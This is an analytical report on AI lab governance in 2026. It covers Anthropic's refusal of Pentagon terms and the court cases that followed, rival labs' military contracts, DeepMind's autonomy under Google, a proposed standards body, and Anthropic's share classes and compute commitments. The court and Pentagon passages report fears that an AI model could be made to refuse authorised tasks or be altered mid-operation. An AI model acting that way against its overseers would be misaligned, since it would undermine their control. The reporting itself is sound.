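Rivals have moved towards outside testing since then, but not towards a government veto. Altman welcomed federal safety standards in September, but the White House accord gave nobody the power to stop a release. Amodei wrote in June that Anthropic's peers were coming around to positions it had held for years. This is true of publishing frameworks and outside assessment, both of which leave the final decision to the company.

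Sacks's charge that Anthropic seeks rules to favor itself has some basis here too. Anthropic employs people to test models and guard their weights, so mandatory testing would require fewer changes from it than from a newcomer. But the thresholds in the state laws exempt small companies, and the June proposal would apply to Anthropic's most profitable models.

The timing of the proposal also counts against the charge that Anthropic mainly wanted favors from its regulator. Anthropic proposed to let the federal government block its products less than four months after that government had ordered every agency to stop using them, so it was not choosing a friendly regulator.

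### Money on both sides

Companies and their leaders have also tried to influence who writes the laws. Leading the Future, a network of political groups that opposes a patchwork of state AI rules, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Bores, who was running for Congress. Meta set up its own political groups. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. In June Amodei promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's new proposals on testing and job losses.

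Anthropic's opponents started earlier and had several times as much money. The independent labs also split again, with OpenAI's president funding one side and Anthropic the other. Anthropic's donation is better evidence of conviction than a supportive letter would be, but a company that wanted rules in its own favor would also pay to elect people who would pass them.

### Two limits that Anthropic would not drop

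A company loses money as soon as it refuses a customer, whereas supporting a law costs it little until the law passes. Anthropic refused a very large customer in February 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military uses that it forbade ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. But its terms had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were in place when the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

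The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use, so it relied on the military to comply.

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on lethal weapons that operate without human control. It argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not reliable enough to direct such weapons. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract in his department.

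Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military and its partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei answered publicly on February 26 that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept. He had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

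About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his declaration covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are military contractors and supply Anthropic with computing power. Anthropic's independent ownership let it refuse, but the government could still threaten the resources it depended on.

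### Two courts, two statutes

The law that Hegseth cited defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, made the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo. He wrote that the company might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation, and that it had demanded an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had offered to consider exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called them in real time. A commander could reasonably find that arrangement unacceptable.

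Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the military had it, and that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticized it in the press. Lin held that punishing Anthropic for that criticism was unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. She noted that Michael had emailed Amodei "we are very close here" on March 4, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier but could not impose a general boycott.

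A week after the ruling, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic.

The federal appeals court in Washington heard the challenge under the other statute and in April refused to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On September 25 the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorized and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US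 government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Katsas's reasoning would apply well beyond this contract, because every safety-focused lab trains its models to refuse some requests. If that training gives the government grounds to fear sabotage, the government could use a lab's public commitment to refusals as evidence against it.

A court has found the wider campaign against Anthropic unlawful, but the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems because the rulings concern different statutes. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*), and the case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree. The full court has reversed rulings that favored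 the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

### What the other companies accepted

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, Altman said OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. Other companies followed over the next two months. The Miami Herald reported that the companies that signed by early May all accepted some version of the "any lawful use" standard that Anthropic had resisted.

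| Company | Control | Terms with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Independent | Kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare; lost the contract |
| OpenAI | Independent | All lawful purposes, but OpenAI runs its own safety systems and serves the model only through the cloud |
| Google | Parent company of Google DeepMind | All lawful uses; Google adjusts safety settings at the government's request |
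| xAI | Owned by SpaceX, under Musk | Any lawful use |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia | Large technology companies | Any lawful use |

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) claims the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on automated high-stakes decisions such as social credit scores. It also argues that OpenAI's version is easier to enforce, because OpenAI's own software can check how the military uses the model, its security-cleared engineers stay involved, and a model that runs only in the cloud can't power a weapon that has to work without a connection. This argument is serious because Anthropic had no way to detect a breach of its own terms.

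The contract's wording is weaker than OpenAI's description of it. The contract bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle relax the requirement. OpenAI replies that the contract applies the laws and policies as they stood when it signed. The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI offered no proof of the protections it claimed, and Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called OpenAI's claim about domestic surveillance "misleading at best".

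Google accepted less control than OpenAI did. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes The Information's reporting that Google's contract says the system should not be used for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance without proper human oversight and control. The same contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions. Some Google researchers protested publicly. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) noted that both companies say they share Anthropic's red lines, but critics say the contract language behind them is not legally binding.

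OpenAI has no parent company and still signed within hours of Anthropic's punishment, so independent ownership doesn't guarantee refusal. Owned companies can also turn down military work. Google withdrew in February from a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. But leaving a contest carries much less risk than defying an ultimatum, and Google signed its broader agreement two months later.

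### Did the refusal change anyone's terms?

Within three days, on March 2, OpenAI added a clause to its contract barring deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys from commercial sources. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

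The clause on purchased data closely matches one of Anthropic's concerns. American agencies can legally buy location records and similar information in bulk, so a promise to obey the law doesn't rule out using AI to analyze them. In his June essay, Amodei called on Congress to close this loophole. OpenAI said it added the language to make its principles clear and did not mention Anthropic's refusal. It was also under heavy criticism for its deal that weekend. The criticism was intense largely because Anthropic had just been punished for insisting on these limits, which gave people a standard for judging OpenAI's contract. The refusal therefore probably contributed to the change, at least indirectly.

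Anthropic's bargaining may have helped OpenAI in another way. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic terms that week containing some of the company's own proposed language on surveillance and autonomy (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*). The Pentagon had therefore already considered such wording when it negotiated with OpenAI.

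The effect did not spread to other labs. Google's terms, agreed almost two months later, were reportedly looser than OpenAI's, and no other major lab is known to have refused the clause. Anthropic was originally the only company with a model on the Pentagon's classified networks, but DW reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements with seven others. The refusal gave the military a reason to find replacements quickly, and the replacements set fewer conditions.

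The earlier example of two labs and one safeguard helps explain why nobody copied Anthropic. A rival that followed Anthropic risked losing its government business and being cut off from every military contractor, while one that signed without the safeguard faced angry employees and bad publicity. The government had made keeping the safeguard far more damaging to a lab than going without it.

Rivals were more willing to defend Anthropic's right to refuse than to refuse themselves. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the designation, and it asked the Pentagon to offer all labs the same terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Several trade associations also filed in support, including TechNet, which represents many large technology companies. Any supplier has an interest in stopping the government from blacklisting companies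 over a contract dispute, so this support is weak evidence that the industry shares Anthropic's limits.

Some people oppose a norm of refusal. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argued that a company shouldn't embed itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Unlike Amodei, elected officials answer to voters for how the country fights. The objection is strong, especially against a supplier that might change its terms during a war, but it is weaker against a company that states its limits before signing and offers to leave if the customer disagrees. In his June essay, Amodei also asks lawmakers to settle the matter by banning domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and putting such weapons under the oversight of courts and senior officials. A law would bind every supplier, including those that have already agreed to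 allow any lawful use.

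## How much influence did DeepMind keep inside Google?

Google bought DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind has spent longer inside a large technology company than any other safety-minded AI lab, so its history is the best evidence available on what such a lab can still do after a sale. Its founders once drafted rules to keep their technology out of autonomous weapons and surveillance, but in April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose.

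### The promises attached to the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the mental abilities of a person. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the company's sale, according to *DeepMind and Google*, a profile in the magazine *1843*. Google bought DeepMind for $600 million in January 2014 and agreed that it would operate as a separate entity.

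The two companies also signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* describes, citing the same profile. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Outsiders never learned who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumored to be members.

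This was a strong promise, but nobody knew when the event it covered would happen. Meanwhile, Google would make many smaller decisions about how to use DeepMind's research, and the contract, as the profile described it, did not cover most of them. In 2018, for instance, Google moved DeepMind's commercial health work into its own health division, which raised fears about patients' privacy. The promise also depended on somebody deciding that a system counted as AGI, which researchers still define differently. The contract never became public, so outsiders can't tell whether it is still in force.

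### A request that Google refused

DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report on the talks. The managers' proposals included a partial spin-off and a legal structure like those nonprofit groups use. The founders believed that no single company should control a technology as powerful as AI.

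Google had paid more than $500 million for DeepMind and was still covering its losses, so it had a financial reason to refuse to give up control. It called off the talks in late April 2021. Hassabis told the staff by video call and added that an ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives, would review DeepMind's work.

Hassabis had much more bargaining power in 2013, when he could still refuse to sell. By 2021 DeepMind depended on Google's money. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google* described Google at the time as keen to earn something from the researchers it was paying for. If the rumor about the first ethics board was right, the founders had also gone from sitting on the body that would control their most dangerous technology to answering to one where Google had the majority.

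OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in late 2022 brought DeepMind even closer to its parent. Fearing for its search business, Google declared a "code red". In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research team. Hassabis wrote in a memo to staff, which Google DeepMind published that day, that the new unit needed to work faster, make decisions more simply and collaborate closely with Google's product teams.

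The merger probably increased Hassabis's influence within Google, though it made DeepMind less independent. He now ran the combined unit, and any safeguard it built into Google's Gemini models could reach the billions of people who use Google's products. The old DeepMind had more freedom but far fewer users. However, the merged unit could use this reach for safety only if Google's management and its researchers agreed, and many of the researchers disagreed with management about military work.

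### The weapons pledge and the staff revolt

In 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the American military, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Hassabis defended the change in a post he wrote with James Manyika, a senior Google executive. They argued that democracies should lead AI development, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to support national security, among other goals.

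His defense makes the episode harder to interpret. He may have changed his mind about military work as the technology spread, or he may have accepted a decision he couldn't stop. Outsiders can't easily tell which when the head of a lab is also an executive of its parent company. Leaders of an independent lab can also change their minds, but they have no parent company whose decision they might be defending.

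The Pentagon agreement of April 2026 caused a larger dispute. Nolan (2026) described it in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, based on interviews with current and former employees. More than 580 Google employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking chief executive Sundar Pichai to reconsider the agreement. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

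Alex Turner, who had spent more than two years on DeepMind's safety team, resigned in June over the agreement. He said he had argued against it inside the company for months without result, and had tried to enlist Jeff Dean, then Google's most senior AI scientist. Other employees also publicly gave the agreement as their reason for leaving, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

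In May a group of DeepMind employees in London began the first formal attempt to unionize a frontier lab, hoping to regain some leverage over how Google uses their work. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. The two sides disagreed early on about which employees the union would represent. A Google spokesperson told Nolan that the process was at an early stage and that the company would negotiate in good faith.

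Google's employees had won the pledge in 2018 by protesting, and in 2026 they protested again without getting the contract changed. Google owned DeepMind both times, so ownership alone can't explain the different results. By 2026 Google was in a close commercial race, its rivals were signing similar contracts, and the government had just punished Anthropic for refusing. But because Google owned DeepMind, the lab could not decline the contract by itself, and its safety staff had to persuade Pichai, who was also responsible for Google's cloud business and its relations with the government.

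### What Hassabis proposed to the rest of the industry

DeepMind has had more success influencing other companies. In 2017, three years after the sale, Legg and other DeepMind researchers worked with Amodei and others at OpenAI to train AI systems using people's judgments about which of two behaviors was better. This work grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method behind both ChatGPT and Claude. It was partly safety research, but the method also made chatbots far more useful, so rivals had a commercial reason to adopt it. In 2024 DeepMind became the third lab to publish a safety framework.

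Hassabis's best claim to influence is a plan he published on July 14, 2026, in his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The month before, he had told an audience that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). The essay proposed that the United States set up a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that polices American brokerage firms. The industry pays for FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

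The AI version would start with voluntary tests and could become a licensing system:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. Any model above the thresholds is a frontier model, whether its developer is American or foreign and whether or not the model is open for anyone to download. Weaker models, such as those from most start-ups and universities, are exempt.
2. A developer voluntarily submits a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
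3. The body tests the model for skills that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that it deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
4. Once the tests prove reliable, a model has to pass them before anyone can release it in the United States.
5. If the danger becomes serious enough, the body can coordinate a slowdown among the frontier labs.

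The labs would help design the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis expected the body to update its tests often, perhaps every three months at first. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said most board members should be independent of the industry and that he hoped the body would be running by the end of the year.

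Amodei had proposed the month before that the government should be able to block a dangerous model. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the main difference was that Amodei wanted a federal agency to have this power from the start, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body whose reviews might become compulsory later. Hassabis's version would be easier for companies to accept, and quicker to set up if it didn't have to wait for Congress. But the companies would pay for their own inspector, so its rigor would depend heavily on the independent board and federal supervision. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questioned why foreign developers would submit to an American body. The only reason Hassabis offered was access to the American market.

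Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, European officials and the heads of other labs before he published the plan. Altman and Nadella were among those who praised it, Peers reported in *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis emerges as unifying voice for the AI industry* (2026) argued that he could speak for the industry because the leaders of rival companies were too controversial. Critics had accused Amodei of spreading fear, for example. Independence had let Amodei speak bluntly, but the public fights that followed may have made him a less acceptable sponsor for a shared institution than a Google executive.

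### From a federal watchdog to an industry body

By mid-September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body together. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN's report that Hassabis's essay had prompted the talks. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown can't have caused them, because it came out on September 12, after the talks had begun, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had confirmed the work on September 15.

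The companies had other reasons to want a common process. In June the US government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. OpenAI then agreed to launch its next model only to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call". At the G7 summit that month, he and Amodei had jointly urged the United States to lead a coalition on AI standards, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*.

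Some talks might therefore have happened without the July essay. But Hassabis probably influenced their timing and almost certainly their form, since the three companies took FINRA as their model, as he had. The evidence for his influence is at least as good as the evidence that Anthropic led OpenAI to promise embedded evaluators. It counts against the claim that a takeover would end a lab's influence on industry norms.

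The plan lost its government backing within weeks. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by The Information that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order had failed to win enough support inside the administration. Li (李), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives a fuller account of the same report and blames public opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027.

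| | Hassabis's plan in July | The companies' plan in late September |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Federal oversight | No federal oversight |
| Testing before release | The body tests models with federal agencies | The body supports outside testers; its members were still debating whether it should run tests itself |
| Power over releases | Passing could become a condition of release in the US | No stated enforcement powers |
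| Open-source models | Included if they meet the thresholds | Probably outside the first round of assessments, along with Meta's models |

The planned body would also set rules for reporting safety incidents and decide which auditors are qualified. Both are useful, particularly since the White House accord soon committed six companies to outside auditors or evaluators but set no qualifications for them. But some people in the industry feared it would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American policy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside assessments can't change companies' behavior by themselves. She wanted companies to have a duty to fix the problems that testers find, but the new body would have no obvious way to impose one.

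Under the plan, Google would accept rules that bound its competitors equally and would not have to give up a product or a contract. The plan is good evidence that a lab inside a large company can lead the industry when its parent has no objection. It is little evidence of whether Hassabis could have campaigned for something Google opposed, as Amodei did when he fought the ban on state AI laws that Amazon and Google were lobbying for.

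### The end of the chief executive's post

Three weeks after publishing his plan, Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive. He became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, and remained head of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Google did not appoint another chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai.

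Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the change moved power from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works. One called it a "small step" in a gradual trend, and another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its separate leadership and research autonomy.

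Hassabis presented the move as his own choice. In his memo, quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), he wrote that he wanted time to think about the big picture and to influence what comes next. He remained active in public and endorsed Amodei's essay in September. The change may have given him more time to work on rules for the industry. But Kavukcuoglu and Pichai now run the operation that builds and releases the models. Both stressed speed in their memos on the day of the announcement, though Kavukcuoglu also wrote that DeepMind's mission to build AI responsibly had not changed.

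Commercial trouble gave Google a reason to reorganize. Its flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed several release dates, and engineers faulted the company for not prioritizing coding enough. In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who helped lead the Gemini project, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize with Hassabis, left for Anthropic. Employees mostly attributed such departures to aggressive recruiting, frustration at falling behind and the prospect of getting rich when a rival went public. Some also described Hassabis as a distant leader. Axios noted that Google did not attribute the leadership change to its delayed models.

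Jeff Dean left Google the same day to start Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation. He told the *New York Times* that the new company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. He was talking about scientific research, not safety, but after 27 years at Google he expected more freedom outside it. Google will invest in the company and provide its cloud services.

### What OpenAI did without an owner

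OpenAI competed with DeepMind for customers and researchers and also dealt with the Pentagon, but it had no parent company that could overrule it. Where both labs made the same change, competition or government pressure is a more likely cause than Google's ownership of DeepMind.

OpenAI and Google moved in the same direction on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, about a year before Google dropped its pledge, and signed its classified agreement with the Pentagon two months before Google did. An independent DeepMind might well have done the same. Google's contract reportedly gave it less control over how the military uses its model than OpenAI's contract gave OpenAI, and DeepMind might have held out for more if it could have negotiated for itself. But the two contracts could differ for many other reasons, including how much each company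 wanted the business.

A lab can put speed first without a corporate parent, as OpenAI did. It declared its own code red in late 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 overtook its models, and its executives dismissed internal warnings about safety in 2026.

Ownership made a clearer difference to DeepMind's structure. Google refused DeepMind's request for a partly independent structure, whereas a nonprofit foundation still appoints OpenAI's board. An independent lab can also lose its leader, as OpenAI briefly did when its board dismissed Altman in 2023, but no other company could have abolished his job or made his successor report to its own chief executive.

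Competition led Google to integrate DeepMind more closely in 2023, when ChatGPT threatened Google, and again in 2026, when Gemini fell behind. Google could do this because it owned DeepMind. An independent lab in the same position would have felt the same pressure to speed up, but its own board would have decided how to respond.

This evidence comes from one lab and one owner. Nobody can know what would have happened to DeepMind if it had stayed independent. It might have run out of money or grown into something much like OpenAI. OpenAI is also an imperfect comparison, because it relied heavily on Microsoft and had a popular product years before the events of 2026. Google may be an unusually good owner for a research lab, since it has its own chips and large profits from other businesses. A poorer or more impatient buyer might have taken control much sooner.

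The evidence about DeepMind's inner workings is thin as well. Much of it comes from a few employees who spoke anonymously during a bad year, and Google disputes important parts of their account. The lab's influence is also hard to separate from that of Hassabis, who has a Nobel Prize and long-standing relationships with the heads of rival labs. If a less famous executive in the same post had written the same plan in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic might not have replied.

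## How far do Anthropic's partners already limit it?

Google could reorganize DeepMind because it owned the lab. It holds 13.4% of Anthropic and can't appoint any of its directors. But Anthropic rents computing power from Google, sells Claude through Google's cloud and has an agreement that lets it ask Google for more money if its revenue stays high enough. It has similar ties to Amazon and, to a lesser extent, Microsoft. Such a partner could make a safety decision expensive for Anthropic without casting a vote. The contracts that Anthropic published with its October 2026 prospectus give some idea of how expensive, though many of the numbers are blacked out.

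### Five classes of shares

Anthropic has separated the right to profits from the right to vote by creating five classes of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also own some | 49.9% of the general shareholder vote, split among all Class A shares | Yes |
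| F | A company formed by the seven co-founders, which holds the only share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds the only share | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote fills three of the seven board seats, so the founders' single share decides all three. According to Zinner (2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), the trust fills the other four, although one of those appointments needs an additional approval.

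No partner can get a board seat by buying stock. At the listing, seven companies bought $26 billion of Class N stock in a private sale: Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. If a partner sells its shares to an unrelated investor, those shares become Class A and gain votes, but Class A never has more than 49.9% of the votes.

Contracts also cap Amazon's stake at 12% and Google's at 14.99%. These caps give Anthropic little protection because each investor can waive its own (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026). Amazon held 14.6% after its loans to Anthropic turned into shares at the listing.

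The trust is better protected from the partners than from Anthropic's founders and employees. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Amazon and Google have no part in such a vote. The employees' share class therefore matters, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that employees lose their Class E stock if they join a competitor.

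An empty board seat can also weaken the trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the trust had filled only three of its four seats shortly before the listing. Others had chosen the remaining three of the six directors, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors and serve renewable one-year terms.

The founders' control can lapse. If most of them can't agree on how to use their share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. If fewer than three of the seven remain in their company for 90 days, the share disappears. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but he thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Its four members in October were the head of a global health charity, the head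 of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

### Money that depends on growth

Partners have more say over when Anthropic gets its money. In March 2026 Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting stock and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. Anthropic can request the additional money only if it meets conditions in certain computing contracts and has met revenue targets for the previous twelve months. Google can defer payments tied to the revenue targets. Anthropic told investors that it had always exceeded these targets, but they are not in the published contract.

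A revenue target can discourage caution even if Google never mentions safety. If Anthropic held back a model for six months and sold less as a result, it might miss a target. Google could then defer the payment on purely financial grounds, just when Anthropic needed money to cover the lost sales.

Under an agreement signed in April, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic stock and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under the two companies' commercial agreements. AMD promised up to $5 billion as its chips arrive. These terms reward Anthropic for growing and for using its investors' hardware.

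Broadcom has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, which Anthropic can use only to pay rent on equipment it leases from Broadcom. The loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic borrows during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter, Broadcom adds the interest to the debt instead of collecting it in cash, so $1 billion borrowed at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years, and at 13% to about $1.90 billion. A dispute with Broadcom could therefore make Anthropic's borrowing much more expensive.

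The listing weakened all of these sources of leverage. Google paid about $10 billion for new shares, which cut the funding it still had to provide from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD likewise paid $2.5 billion early. Excluding Broadcom's loans, the three companies' conditional funding is now at most $27.5 billion. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and private sale. A threat to withhold funding would worry Anthropic much less now than in 2024.

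### What Anthropic owes for computing power

Most of Anthropic's future spending will go to the companies that supply its compute. Sean (2026) gives the figures for the three large clouds in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Zinner describes the terms for leaving. Rijo (2026) gives the total for Broadcom's leases in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*.

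| Supplier | Commitment | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion, to July 2033 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion, to April 2036 | Anthropic can leave only after a serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion, to May 2033 | Anthropic can leave after a serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix, or cancel capacity that never arrives |
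| Broadcom | $161.2 billion of equipment leases | Broadcom also offers loans to pay the rent |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion, into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and other providers of Google's chips | An estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, for delivery from 2028 to 2031 | The amount depends on price, delivery and other conditions |

Some of these rows are minimums and others can end early, so they don't add up to a single debt. The final prospectus put all of Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure.

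Anthropic must pay its three cloud providers their minimums "regardless of actual usage". About $70.7 billion of its commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, which would come to about $68 billion over a full year, slightly less than these payments alone. Anthropic could cover the difference from its cash, but not for many years as the payments grow. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave whenever they like.

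These bills probably limit Anthropic's choices more than any partner's opinions do. A lab with few fixed costs can slow down and shrink for a while. Anthropic has promised to buy capacity that will only pay for itself if demand for Claude keeps rising, so each month of delay costs it money, and it agreed to this before it knew why it might want to delay. It accepted these terms voluntarily, though under competitive pressure. An independent lab that had bought as much capacity would have the same problem, even with a single supplier or with no suppliers among its shareholders.

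*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers. This could make it less dependent on cloud providers, but it would still need chips from companies such as Broadcom and Nvidia.

### If Google's chips came late

Suppose Google's managers dislike a law that Anthropic is campaigning for and let some of the promised capacity arrive three months late. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the contracts give a rough idea of the damage it would do.

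Anthropic would pay Google about $4.4 billion a quarter if it spread its minimum evenly from October 2026 to July 2033, but payments will probably start lower and rise. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, found $29.2 billion of longer-term payments for 2027 in Anthropic's table of commitments, or $7.3 billion a quarter across all the suppliers in the table. Google accounts for 44% of the minimums that Anthropic owes the three cloud providers, so a reasonable guess for Google in 2027 is $3 billion a quarter.

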